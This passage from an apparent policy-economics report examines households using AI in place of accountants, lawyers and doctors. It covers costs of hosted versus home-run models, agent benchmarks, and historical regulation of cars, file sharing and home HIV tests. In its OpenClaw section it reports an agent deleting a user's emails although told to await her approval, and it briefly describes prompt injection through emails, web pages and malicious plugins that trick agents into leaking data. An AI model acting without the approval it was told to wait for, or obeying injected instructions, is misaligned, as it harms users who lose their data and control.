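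None of these datasets can separate the three changes. The data from Chatterji and colleagues and from Iscenko and colleagues show the topic of a conversation, but not whether the user had an accountant last year or saw a doctor the next day. Blank and colleagues followed the same households over time, but only on their computers. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that people treat ChatGPT as a first-line resource for health, but this might replace a doctor's visit or lead to one. The participants were mostly gig workers and students, so they may not represent their countries.

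Sorting questions by category helps a little in telling whether people use AI in place of a professional. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), which also draws on real conversations from four countries, separates questions about symptoms and test results from questions about finding a clinic or booking an appointment. Someone who asks how to book an appointment is probably not avoiding the doctor, but a question about a rash doesn't show whether the person also plans to see a doctor.

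Records of what people did before and after using AI would give a better answer. In the United States, paid preparers have to sign the tax returns they prepare, so the tax agency could count the people who stopped paying for help. Court records show which parties have no lawyer, but they are harder to interpret because a rise in that number could include both people who dropped a lawyer and people who would otherwise have given up their claim.

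### The uncounted hours

The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures the hours people work at home, although Frey writes that nobody does. In its 2025 survey, people spent an average of 1.99 hours a day on household activities. Coyle makes the narrower complaint that the American survey is small (about 7,700 people took part in 2024) and that most other rich countries run theirs less often. A diary entry for an hour of household paperwork also does not show whether an accountant used to do it.

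Economists disagree about what self-service does to measured productivity, which is output divided by paid hours. Frey says it raises productivity and company profits. In a comment published with the study by Iscenko and colleagues, Coyle warns that an innovation can seem to reduce productivity when it moves activity into the home. Either can happen, depending on what the firm still sells. A supermarket with self-checkout sells the same groceries with fewer paid hours, so its productivity rises.

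If a household does its own tax return and its accountant finds no other client, both the accountant's fee and the accountant's hours leave the statistics. Suppose the accountant charged £120 for two hours' work, while the average worker produces £50 an hour. The economy loses two hours in which output was £60 an hour, so average productivity falls slightly, even though the household still has its return. Measured productivity could therefore fall when households take over well-paid professional work, whereas it would have risen when they took over laundry if laundry workers produced less than the average.

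Iscenko and colleagues estimate the value of the time that AI saves at home, but they had to assume how much time it saves. Americans spend an average of 17.8 hours a week on household tasks such as cooking, shopping, childcare and repairs. If AI saved 0.5 percent of that time, or about five minutes a week, and an hour were worth $12.02, the saving would total about $15 billion a year for all American adults. At 5 percent, it would be about $149 billion. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that this hourly value is low for legal or tax work. Their calculation also leaves out Frey's main worry, any new work that people take on because AI makes it possible.

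The claim that paid professional work is shrinking has the least evidence. Coyle's comment gives official figures for eight groups of services that households could in principle provide for themselves, such as childcare, home health care and food service. Their share of American payroll jobs rose from about 11 percent in 1990 to 15.7 percent in 2025, even as people started booking their own flights and doing their own banking. But much of this work is physical, which chatbots cannot do, so the figures are weak evidence about accountants and lawyers.

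### Knowing what to ask

Frey objects that people who use a self-service tool get answers only to the questions they think to ask, whereas an expert can tell them what to ask. An accountant, for example, can point out a deduction the client did not know existed. The household that lets a room might ask a chatbot how to declare the rent and get a correct answer, but never learn that it could have claimed an allowance.

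A chatbot can also ask questions before it answers. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of chatbots that seek more context, describes earlier experiments in which dermatologists secretly wrote a chatbot's replies. People sent more messages and answered more questions than when talking to a language model. This suggests that part of the gap comes from how the model runs the conversation, which developers can change. Patients would still have to recognise which symptoms matter and describe them accurately, without a doctor's examination.

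For the same reason, a model's score on a medical or legal exam does not show how well it would serve an ordinary user. The exam writer has already picked out the relevant facts. Reviewing real conversations helps only partly, because a reviewer can judge the answer but cannot know about a symptom the user never mentioned. A proper test would give ordinary people the same tax, legal or medical problem and have some use a current model, some consult a professional and some work alone. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) leaves open whether the answers people receive are accurate and whether people benefit from relying on them.

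How much a missed question matters also depends on what the user would have done without AI. A household that replaces a good accountant with AI may lose an allowance it used to get. A tenant who would otherwise have ignored an eviction notice can gain from advice that is worse than a lawyer's, as long as it isn't badly wrong. This is another reason to find out which users are replacing professionals.

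### Handing the work to an agent

An agent might do nearly all the work on a user's taxes, so the user wouldn't have to learn about tax or spend an evening on it. On this view, using an agent is delegation rather than self-service, much like hiring an accountant.

Agents have improved quickly enough to make this objection serious. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent at the time met that standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, and about 21 percent for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and its own Claude Opus 5.5. Success on freelance projects may not carry over to a family's tax return. *LifeVal* (2026), a newer benchmark, tests agents on consumer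 tasks such as personal finance, health and dealing with government services. Because many such tasks have no comparable market wage, *LifeVal* surveyed 3,837 people on what they would pay for help.

At a 41 percent success rate, the user still has to check each result. Suppose that a household needs ten hours to do its own tax return, that an agent succeeds with probability p, and that the household starts over if a check shows the agent has failed. If the check takes c hours, delegation takes c + 10(1 − p) hours on average, so it saves time only when c is less than 10p. Checking had to take less than 15 minutes for delegation to save time at the success rate of October 2025, but it can take just over four hours at the rate of November 2026.

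| Agent's success rate | Average hours if checking takes 2 hours | Hours to do the return without an agent |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 percent | 11.75 | 10 |
| 41.3 percent | 7.9 | 10 |
| 90 percent | 3 | 10 |

Delegation saves the household about a fifth of its time at 41.3 percent and most of its time at 90 percent, where checking takes up two of the three remaining hours. Frey's worry about overload therefore weakens as agents improve, as long as people do not use the saved time to take on many more tasks.

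The calculation assumes that the household's check catches every mistake, which is optimistic for someone without professional skill. The household can compare the interest on the form with its bank statement, but it will not notice a missing allowance it has never heard of. It could ask a second model to check the return, although both models may miss the same thing. It could also pay an accountant to review the return for half an hour. Most of the work would then have moved into the home, but the household would still be paying for a smaller professional service.

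Delegating to an agent also differs from hiring an accountant because the household is responsible for the result, unless a company has promised a correct tax return. The household is therefore still serving itself, even if it only spends an hour checking the agent's work. Frey, in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, argues that companies will need audit trails and clear standards of due diligence before agents can move money and file paperwork for them. Households also need to know what their agents did, but they have no compliance department to check.

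## Whether users will run the AI themselves or rent it from a provider

A household that does its own tax return with AI can rent a hosted model for the month it needs one, or buy a machine that can run a model at home. Renting is much cheaper for most households and gives them a better model. Running one at home makes sense mainly for people who use AI for hours a day, have strong reasons for privacy, or have tasks easy enough for a small model on a computer they already own.

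### Why hosting is cheap

To produce each word of an answer, a chip has to read the model's weights from memory. This reading takes much of the time, but one reading can serve many users' answers at once, so providers process requests in batches. A home machine usually has only one request to work on, so each reading serves a single answer.

*Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan et al., 2025) measured how processing requests in batches affects energy use on an Nvidia B200, a data-centre chip. When the chip processed 64 requests at once instead of one, its power draw rose from 255 watts to 883, but the energy per answer fell. It fell from 6,449 joules to 548 for Qwen3-8B, a small model, and by a factor of almost 20 for GPT-OSS-120B, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI. An Apple M4 Max, the chip in a high-end desktop Mac, uses about 30 times as much energy per correct answer as the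 B200 does when it runs the same models in batches.

Electricity is still a small part of the cost. The study's figures imply that a question to GPT-OSS-120B on the Mac takes about 17,000 joules, which costs less than a tenth of a cent at 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. The larger cost is the machine, which mostly sits idle. An average question in the study, which included many hard reasoning problems, kept the Mac busy for about 100 seconds. A household that asks 30 such questions a day would use it for 50 minutes, while a provider can fill the other 23 hours with other people's questions. Laundries also kept their machines busier than households did, but an AI provider has the further advantage that one machine can process questions from 64 users at the same time.

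### A break-even calculation

The usual way to run a fairly good model at home is to buy a gaming graphics card. Nvidia's best, the RTX 5090, cost under $2,500 in August 2025, when the research group Epoch AI looked at home hardware. The price has at least doubled since, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's top-end RTX 5090 gaming GPU now costs at least $5,000*, and TechRadar's *Nvidia RTX 5090 GPU prices skyrocket to $9,000* reports prices as high as $9,000.

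Suppose a household buys the card for $5,000, puts it in a desktop computer it already owns, and uses it for four years, after which the card has no resale value. The card draws 500 watts for an hour a day, electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, and a chatbot subscription costs $20 a month. All these figures except the card's price are round assumptions. The card then costs $1,250 a year plus $33 for electricity, compared with $240 for the subscription. For the two options to cost the same, the card's price would have to fall to about $830 or the subscription's would have to rise to about $107 a month. A household that wants help only with its tax return could subscribe for one month for $20.

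The next table changes the assumptions.

| Case | Running it at home, per year | Hosted, per year |
|---|---|---|
| One person, an hour a day | $1,283 | $240 |
| The same, with the card at $2,500 | $658 | $240 |
| Five people sharing the card, cost per person | $283 | $240 |
| Agent working six hours a day, against a leading hosted model | $1,447 | $2,190 |
| The same agent, against a hosted model about as good as the home one | $1,447 | $170 to $620 |
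| Small model on a laptop the household already owns | $4 | $240 |

Heavy use seems to favour running the AI on one's own graphics card. Providers charge by the token, a unit a little shorter than a word. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a leading Chinese model, costs $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). An agent that reads 2 million tokens a day and writes 200,000 would cost $6 a day, or $2,190 a year.

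But the card cannot run a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro. A fairer comparison is with a hosted model only as good as those the card can run, which Epoch AI put at six to twelve months behind the best. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter over the past three years. At that rate, a hosted model six months behind would cost 28 percent as much as a leading one, and a model twelve months behind would cost 8 percent as much, which makes hosting the cheaper option again.

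Privacy can justify the extra cost of running AI at home. Someone who uses AI for an hour a day pays about $1,040 a year extra to keep everything at home. Few households would pay that to hide their bank interest from a provider, but a lawyer with confidential files might. Five lawyers who shared the card would pay about $43 each. People who can make do with a small model on their own laptop pay almost nothing for privacy.

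Recent price changes have favoured renting AI from a provider. TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) found that graphics cards had become 35 percent more expensive in three months. But better small models make it easier for users to run AI themselves, because a household can do the same task on cheaper hardware, perhaps hardware it already owns.

### How far open-weight models lag

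A household that runs its own model also has to accept one that lags behind the best closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) estimated this lag by finding, for each open-weight model, the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

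The lag has not clearly shrunk. At release, it was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch AI, using its own index of abilities, found that the lag averaged four months from January to May 2026.

Open models probably lag by more than three or four months on everyday work. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to questions they have seen, and a household's problems are more like the private questions. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in spotting mistakes in half-built IKEA furniture, and a similar lag in cyber abilities. All these comparisons leave out stronger models that developers have not released.

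### Weights to download and weights to run at home

Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but almost no household could run it. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the model has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1,500 gigabytes. An RTX 5090 has 32 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone would fill 47 cards, which would cost $235,000. The three-month lag therefore applies to companies that can rent or buy servers.

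The best guide to what home hardware can run is Epoch AI's estimate from August 2025. Epoch found that models small enough to run on one top gaming graphics card matched the best models of six to twelve months earlier, but warned that the real lag might be longer because developers often tune small models for particular benchmarks. If the lag hasn't changed, a household with such a card in December 2026 can run a model roughly as good as the best one from six to twelve months before.

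How much a year's lag matters depends on the task. On the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, one agent succeeds two times in five, while another about a year older almost always fails. But last year's model may do just as well as a newer one at helping someone word a letter to their landlord.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested how well models small enough to run at home answer ordinary questions. They gave about a million questions, roughly half of them real questions to ChatGPT and most of the rest reasoning problems, to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters for each word. The best single model that could run at home answered 23.2 percent successfully in 2023, 48.7 percent in 2024 and 71.3 percent in 2025.

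The study's headline figure is higher, at 88.7 percent, but it includes every question that at least one of the local models got right. A household does not know in advance which model that will be, so 71.3 percent is closer to the success rate it would get. Even that may overstate the local models' ability, because an AI judge marked the chat answers by comparing them with those of Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and counted a tie as a success. The same judge passed 89.2 percent of GPT-OSS-120B's chat answers but only 81.9 percent of those from GPT-5, then OpenAI's best model, which suggests the chat test is poor at separating good models from very good ones.

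Exam questions with a known right answer distinguish between them better. The table shows GPT-OSS-120B's results in the fields closest to the services households might take over.

| Field | Chat questions | Hard multiple-choice exam | Graduate-level exam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business and finance | 89.3% | 82.9% | 52.5% |
| Medicine | 88.9% | 78.8% | 48.0% |
| Law | 87.1% | 61.5% | 43.6% |

The model did about as well on everyday legal questions as on financial ones, but much worse on questions that needed specialist knowledge. These results are for models from 2025. Current small models should do better, though closed models have improved too.

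The study provides less evidence on agents, which it tested on only 245 tasks. An open-weight model called MiniMax-M2.5 completed 14.2 percent of a set of general-assistant tasks on the Mac and 16.4 percent on a server with eight data-centre chips. The Mac's completion rate was only slightly lower, but each task took 11 times as long. Phones are more limited. A very small model running on an iPhone 16 Pro took 37 seconds per question and was right 38 percent of the time.

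### Who uses which kind of model

Most of the revenue goes to hosted closed models. Stewart puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at $65 billion and OpenAI's at $40 billion. Six leading Chinese AI companies, several of which release their best models as open weights, together earn about $11 billion. Revenue exaggerates closed models' share of use because open-weight models are usually cheaper. It also includes business spending, but ChatGPT's wide use outside work suggests that closed models lead among households too.

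Hosted open-weight models do a great deal of work that most people never see. According to SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, the hosting company Fireworks processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API was handling at the end of March. Fireworks sells mainly to companies that build their own products. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that open models will gain most in repetitive automated tasks, which is consistent with this kind of use. Someone using an app may be using an open-weight model without knowing it, but the company that hosts the model still handles the request.

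Many people have an AI model on their phone or computer because it came with the device or browser. Having a model is weak evidence that they use it, since someone whose laptop browser includes Gemini Nano may never send it a request.

Use of self-installed models is the hardest to count, because a model that works offline leaves no record with any company. Download counts don't reliably measure use, since one person may try ten models and a company may copy one file to a thousand machines. The price of the hardware and the effort of setup suggest that self-installed models account for by far the smallest share of household use.

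### OpenClaw

The most popular example of AI that people run on their own computers is OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025. It was first called Clawd, then Clawdbot and Moltbot. The user installs it on a computer, gives it access to accounts and files, and sends it tasks through an ordinary messaging app. OpenClaw passes each task to a language model, carries out the steps the model generates, and reports back.

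That model usually runs on a provider's servers. The agent program needs very little computing power, and Saad-Falcon and colleagues cite an imitation called MimiClaw that runs on a $5 chip. Such a chip cannot hold a capable model, so the model has to run elsewhere. A household that used OpenClaw to do its taxes would control the program, its permissions and its files, but would normally send its bank statements to a provider. It could instead connect OpenClaw to a model at home, but the work would be slower and less reliable.

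*Designing Loyalty*, a Stanford policy brief (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), describes a surge in the popularity of OpenClaw, an AI agent, in the United States and China after its release, and says its makers designed it without safety or security guardrails. Such an agent reads emails and web pages written by strangers, which can contain hidden instructions that trick the model into leaking data, an attack known as prompt injection. Plugins, which give the agent new abilities, can also be malicious.

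An agent can also do damage without being attacked. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox, although she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval. If a professional can lose control of the agent this way, most households are unlikely to do better.

In March 2026 the Chinese authorities moved to limit OpenClaw's use in banks, government agencies and state-owned companies. They cited prompt injection, malicious plugins and the risk that the agent would misread what its user wanted. These limits applied to institutions, which can tell their staff what to install, but people who used OpenClaw at home had no employer to pass on such an order.

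### Whose side the agent is on

People may want their own agent for reasons that have little to do with cost. *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues that whom an agent works for matters most. A platform agent belongs to a company such as Google or Amazon and serves that company's business interests. An agent advocate acts only for its user, as a lawyer is supposed to act only for the client.

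The argument starts from what online platforms already do. They track their users, decide what they see, favour some sellers and set rules users must follow. An agent that reads someone's email, books their travel and buys their groceries would know far more about them than a search engine does. It could also make choices that its user never sees. Someone searching for a savings account can scroll past the advertisements, but if they ask an agent to open one, they may not find out that a better account existed.

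Leaving would be harder too, because after several years an agent would have learned a great deal about its user, and a new one would have to start again. Platforms could also make their sites work best with their own agents. Kapoor and colleagues mention as a precedent that eBay detects and blocks users' attempts to exchange contact details.

Amazon already has an agent with this conflict of interest. Its "Buy for Me" feature, introduced in April 2025, buys products from other companies' websites without the shopper leaving the Amazon app. Genasci Smith and colleagues point out that Amazon does not tell shoppers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against the alternatives. Amazon therefore has a motive and an opportunity to steer customers, but this is not evidence that it has done so.

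An agent advocate does not have to run on the user's own hardware. Kapoor and colleagues would accept an encrypted private cloud, and they mostly propose changes to the market, including public access to computing power and to models that platforms do not own, common technical standards, and rules that stop platforms from shutting out competitors. Genasci Smith and colleagues would instead impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that build and offer agents. If such a duty worked, a hosted agent could also serve its user's interests. A local agent can still serve somebody else's interests if a company wrote its instructions.

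*The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 economics paper, draws a similar contrast between agents that users bring to a platform and agents that the platform supplies. A user's agent can compare prices across many shops, so it puts pressure on all of them. A shop's own agent has better access to stock, past orders and refunds, and the shop has an incentive to keep that advantage. The user's agent is therefore most useful where shops have to give it access, which is why Kapoor and colleagues ask for regulation as well as better software.

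Most people will probably take whatever agent comes with their phone, browser or favourite shop. Kapoor and colleagues largely agree, and call platform agents the default path. Platform companies already have the users and the data, and they have billions of dollars of investment to recover. Google has close to 90 percent of the search market, although DuckDuckGo is free and takes a minute to set up. Some users think Google is better, but many have probably never compared the two.

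This reply is convincing about self-installed agents, but it does not show that all AI will be hosted. Device makers can also include a model on the user's own device by default, as Apple and Google already do.

### Why a mixture is likely to last

Hosted models suit work that is occasional or difficult, which includes most of the professional services a household might take over. A tax return comes once a year, and a mistake is expensive enough to justify using the best model available. Local models suit work that is frequent, easy or private, such as sorting receipts, searching old emails or summarising a letter from the hospital. Running a large model at home suits the few people who would use it heavily and have a strong need for privacy, especially if they can share the equipment.

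A phone can answer an easy question itself and pass a hard one to a provider. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated a day of 80 million questions divided this way. Even when the software that sorted the questions was right only 80 percent of the time, the system cost 59 percent less than sending every question to one large hosted model. Most of the saving came from using smaller models, though, so a provider could get much of it by running small models on its own servers. Whoever writes the sorting software decides which questions leave the device, and a household may not notice when a question is sent to a provider.

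Better local models do not necessarily reduce demand for hosted ones. Interconnects describes open models as making a task much cheaper once they can do it, while the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, and people keep paying for those. If the models that run on home hardware stay six to twelve months behind the best hosted ones, a household could do this year's hard task on its own machine next year, but by then it may want a hosted agent for something no model can do today.

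More users would rent AI from a provider if developers stopped releasing open-weight models, perhaps because they earned too little or because chip export rules held back the Chinese companies that make the best ones. Higher prices for memory and graphics cards would have the same effect. More users would run AI at home if subscriptions became several times more expensive, or if people lost trust in providers after a serious leak. The largest change would come if the best models stopped improving, because the models that home machines can run would then catch up, and most households would have little reason to keep paying for a hosted one.

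## How oversight changed when earlier services moved to users

When a household takes over work that a firm used to do, a regulator may lose the firm it used to inspect. Three earlier cases show that this does not always weaken oversight. Governments rebuilt much of their supervision of travel after cars replaced trains and buses. Copyright owners never regained control over people who shared music files at home. US regulators kept HIV testing in clinics for decades, then allowed a home test that they had checked before it went on sale.

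### Cars

Britain has had government railway inspectors since 1840. They dealt with a limited number of companies that hired their own drivers and maintained their own trains. The car put amateurs in charge of the vehicle. The authorities no longer knew who was driving, whether that person was competent, what state the brakes were in, or whether anyone the driver injured would receive compensation.

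They filled these gaps slowly. Massachusetts began registering vehicles in 1903. According to Fun 107's *Massachusetts License Plates Have More History Than You Think*, this followed a petition from Henry Lee Higginson, the founder of the Boston Symphony Orchestra, who was tired of people speeding near his summer estate. Britain introduced number plates and driving licences in 1904, but the licences only identified drivers until 1935, when Britain began requiring new drivers to pass a test.

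Compulsory insurance covered harm caused by drivers who could not pay for it. From 1927, Massachusetts registered a car only if its owner had at least $5,000 of insurance for injuries to other people, and Britain passed a similar requirement in 1930. Papers Past's *Compulsory Insurance*, a 1926 press report, estimated that only a quarter of the 20 million motor vehicles in the United States were insured. The American Automobile Association opposed compulsory insurance, partly because it expected insured drivers to become reckless.

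Massachusetts did later have more frequent injury claims than any other state. But the share of its claims that were for less than $500 was about twice that of other states, which suggests that people had become more willing to claim for small injuries, not that they were driving worse. Most other states later adopted compulsory insurance, according to Consumer Watchdog's *History of Auto Insurance*.

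Governments also regulated the car itself. Britain introduced a roadworthiness test for older cars in 1960, and the United States has set federal safety standards for new vehicles since the late 1960s. *50 Years of Vehicle Safety Standards Saved Hundreds of Thousands of Lives*, by the US road safety agency NHTSA, estimates that the standards prevented more than 860,000 deaths between 1968 and 2019, or about 16,500 a year. NHTSA is judging its own rules, and nobody can observe how manufacturers would have built cars without them. Still, US road deaths fell from more than 52,000 in 1970 to about 36,000 in 2019 while traffic grew, and Owens, in *Traffic Safety*, puts the 2019 fatality rate at a quarter of the 1970 rate.

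The standards apply to manufacturers, so millions of drivers became safer through rules that only a few companies had to follow. Regulating manufacturers works less well once the cars have been sold, because a recall depends on each owner making an appointment, whereas a bus company can take its whole fleet to the workshop. The Congressional Research Service's *Motor Vehicle Safety* (2020) describes the largest recall in US history, of more than 63 million Takata airbags. Five years after the government ordered it, nearly 16 million potentially defective airbags were still in place.

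Even with all these rules, travelling by car is more dangerous than travelling with a professional driver. The table gives deaths per billion passenger-kilometres, where one passenger-kilometre is one person travelling one kilometre.

| Area and period | Car | Bus or coach | Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, 2012–2021 | about 2.3 | about 0.23 | 0.077 |
| Great Britain, average of 2011–2021 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

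The EU figures come from the EU's railway agency, ERA (2024), which reports that car occupants are 30 times as likely to die as train passengers over the same distance. The British row is the average of the yearly figures in a government answer to Parliament, reprinted in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Transport*. The answer gives each figure to only one decimal place, so the British train average is rough.

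Trains run on their own track, so they are a poor guide to how much professional drivers contribute to safety. Buses share the road with cars. In Britain, bus passengers die about a fifth as often as people in cars, and in the EU about a tenth as often. Some of that gap exists because buses are heavier and many run on slow streets, so the figures don't measure how much safety people lost by driving themselves.

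The table also leaves out people outside the vehicle. According to the Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* (2025), 1,251 people died in collisions involving a car in 2024, but only 692 were in cars. The other 559 were mostly pedestrians, motorcyclists and cyclists. Whoever was at fault, these deaths help explain why governments did not leave drivers to bear their own risks.

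### Home recording and file sharing

Copyright owners, rather than government inspectors, did most of the policing of films and music. Before home recording, they needed to watch only the businesses that made, sold, rented or broadcast copies. A video recorder let a family make its own copy at home, where copyright owners could not see it.

Two film companies, Universal and Disney, therefore sued the manufacturer. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Sony Corp. of Am. v. Universal City Studios, Inc*, they argued that Sony was liable for its customers' copying because it made and sold the Betamax recorder. In 1984 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that Sony, although it was a central supplier, was not liable for what users did. The Court held that a company could sell a copying machine capable of substantial lawful use, and that recording a programme at home to watch later was lawful.

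Tapes were slow to copy and lost quality with each copy, which limited the damage, but digital files could be copied quickly and without loss. Congress responded partly by making individual users liable to prosecution for infringement, which Yochai Benkler's chapter *The Battle Over the Institutional Ecology of the Digital Environment* lists among the changes to US law between 1995 and 1998.

Napster, which started in 1999, let people copy songs directly from each other's computers, but its servers kept the index of who had which song. This gave the record companies a company to sue. In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Napster was probably liable, because it knew about the infringement and could have blocked it. Napster took part in every search, whereas Sony had no further contact with a recorder after selling it. Napster shut down its service that July, after a court ordered it to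 keep infringing songs off the system.

Users moved to programs such as Grokster, which had no central index. The lower courts thought that the Sony ruling protected the companies behind these programs, since the programs could also be used to share lawful files. In 2005 the Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a company is liable if it distributes a tool with the aim of promoting infringement. It pointed out that Grokster had tried to attract former Napster users. Grokster closed within months, but the copying continued because the programs were already on people's computers and other programs could do the same job.

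By then the record companies had started suing users. From 2003, their investigators joined the networks, noted the internet addresses of people offering songs, and used the courts to make internet companies name the subscribers. The record companies had taken action against about 35,000 people by the end of 2008, when they announced they would stop bringing such cases. Most people settled for a few thousand dollars. Jammie Thomas-Rasset of Minnesota refused, and after three trials and an appeal she owed $222,000 for 24 songs, or $9,250 a song. Few households could pay that, and millions of other people shared files and never heard from a lawyer.

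Hosted streaming did more than the lawsuits to bring listeners back from file sharing. Listeners switched mainly because streaming was cheap and easier than hunting for files, though the lawsuits may have made file sharing less attractive. Spotify opened in the United States in 2011, and streaming now brings in more than four-fifths of the money Americans spend on recorded music. A streaming company pays for licences, records what each subscriber plays, and can remove a song for everyone at once, so copyright owners again have a supplier to deal with.

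### Home tests for HIV

In the 1980s, counselling was compulsory before and after an HIV test at a clinic, according to Scientific American's *Over-the-counter OraQuick HIV test*. Health authorities could check that trained staff did the test, explained the result and reported infections. Companies soon proposed home testing kits, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical tests in the United States, refused to consider them.

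Opponents feared that people who learned alone that they had a fatal disease might kill themselves. They also expected some users to do the test incorrectly, and others to take a negative result as proof that they were safe. Supporters replied that many infected people would never go to a clinic, so their only alternative to a home test was no test. This argument was stronger by the late 1990s, because drugs could then keep people with HIV alive for many years, which gave them a much better reason to find out early.

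The FDA loosened its position on home HIV testing in steps. In 1996 it approved a kit that let people take a blood sample at home, post it to a laboratory and phone for the result, so professionals still did the analysis and counselling. In 2002 it approved a rapid test that outreach workers could use outside laboratories, and in 2004 a version of the OraQuick test for trained staff. Before approving OraQuick for home use, it also considered whether untrained people could read the result and whether they would then see a doctor.

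Gaffney (2012) reported in *US Regulators Approve First Over-the-counter HIV Test Kit* that the FDA's advisers voted 17–0 for the home test in May 2012. The agency approved it in July. The user swabs their gums, puts the swab in a vial and reads the result within 40 minutes. According to the FDA (2012), the test detects 92 percent of infections, so it misses about one in twelve. It gives a false positive to about one uninfected person in 5,000. The next table applies these rates to a million users, under two assumptions about how many have HIV.

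| Share of users with HIV | Infections found | Infections missed | False positives | Positive results that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 920 | 80 | 200 | 82 percent |
| 1 percent | 9,200 | 800 | 198 | 98 percent |

The FDA tells every user who tests positive to get a follow-up test, which identifies false positives. The follow-up also brings people with real infections back to a clinic, where health authorities can count them. People whose infections the first test missed have no such prompt to return, and some may infect others because they believe they are safe.

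The same test catches about 99 percent of infections when trained staff use it, about seven percentage points more than when people use it at home. Whether home testing is still worthwhile depends on how many users would otherwise have gone to a clinic. The home test finds 920 of every 1,000 infected people who use it. If 929 or more of them would have gone to a clinic instead, the clinic would have found at least as many. If only half would have gone, the home test finds about 425 more, provided that people act on the result. FDA officials were counting on the home test to reach people who would not otherwise have gone to a clinic. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, estimated that 1.2 million Americans had HIV and that about one in five of them did not know.

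Oversight moved from the person giving the test to the product. The FDA checked the kit's accuracy before it went on sale, and the manufacturer had to run a 24-hour telephone helpline in place of the counsellor. The approval figures show how accurate the test is, but not how many users called the helpline or saw a doctor.

### Zittrain on tethered devices

A user can own a device that its maker still controls. Jonathan Zittrain, a legal scholar at Harvard, argues in *Tethered Appliances, Software as Service, and Perfect Enforcement* (2008) that this makes the user much easier to regulate. He contrasts open computers, on which owners can install any program, with "tethered" devices, which keep contacting the vendor for updates and which only the vendor can change. A government that wants to change what people do with a tethered device can order the vendor to alter it.

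The main example is a Texas patent case in which TiVo sued EchoStar, a satellite television company, over its digital video recorders and won. In 2006 the court ordered EchoStar to disable the recording function in all but 192,708 of the infringing boxes that customers already had. No court would have sent officers to collect millions of boxes from people's homes, but EchoStar could have turned off the recorders with a software update. A stay kept them working while EchoStar appealed.

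A vendor can also build limits into a device before selling it, or use the device to collect information. TiVo could tell that its customers had replayed one moment of the 2004 Super Bowl halftime show three times as often as any other. The FBI had at least one carmaker reprogram an in-car assistance system so that agents could listen to conversations inside the car.

With open computers, a government must either accept what Zittrain calls "much leakier enforcement" or pursue individuals at much greater expense. Leaky enforcement still has some effect, because most people who meet an obstacle online go elsewhere instead of finding a way around it. But one skilled person can put a workaround into a program that anyone else can run with a double-click.

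In 2010 a US court ordered the company behind LimeWire, a popular file-sharing program, to disable searching and downloading. The company could do this remotely in recent versions, but older versions kept working, and within weeks someone had released a modified copy without the company's controls.

Zittrain did not welcome easier regulation. The tools that let a court stop patent infringement also let a repressive government censor and spy on people, and they carry out mistaken decisions as efficiently as good ones. Zittrain describes an American service that helped Iranians get round their government's internet filters but also filtered out pornography. Its filter blocked every address that contained "ass", including the US State Department's page for its embassies.

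Zittrain also feared that viruses and other security problems would drive people from open computers to tethered devices. A reviewer on the Technology Liberation Front, a technology policy blog, objected that both kinds of device could thrive together. The reviewer was largely right. Most people now carry a tethered phone, but they can still buy a computer that runs whatever they install. But the objection doesn't refute the argument about regulation, because rules applied through vendors will still reach most people, even if anyone determined to avoid them can use an open computer.

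### Which conditions hold for AI

Four features help explain why oversight recovered in some of these cases and not in others. The table uses these features to compare the cases with a hosted model and with an open-weight model downloaded to a user's own computer.

| Tool | Can others see its use? | Can users copy it? | Can users pay for harm to others? | Does a central supplier remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
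| Car | Yes, on public roads | No | Usually, through insurance | Yes, the manufacturer |
| File-sharing program | Partly, through internet addresses | Yes | Rarely | Napster, yes; later networks, no |
| Home HIV test | No | No | No insurance requirement | Yes, the manufacturer |
| Hosted AI model | The provider can | No | Not always, but the provider may be able to | Yes, the provider |
| Downloaded open-weight model | Usually not | Yes | Not always | No, once the user has a copy |

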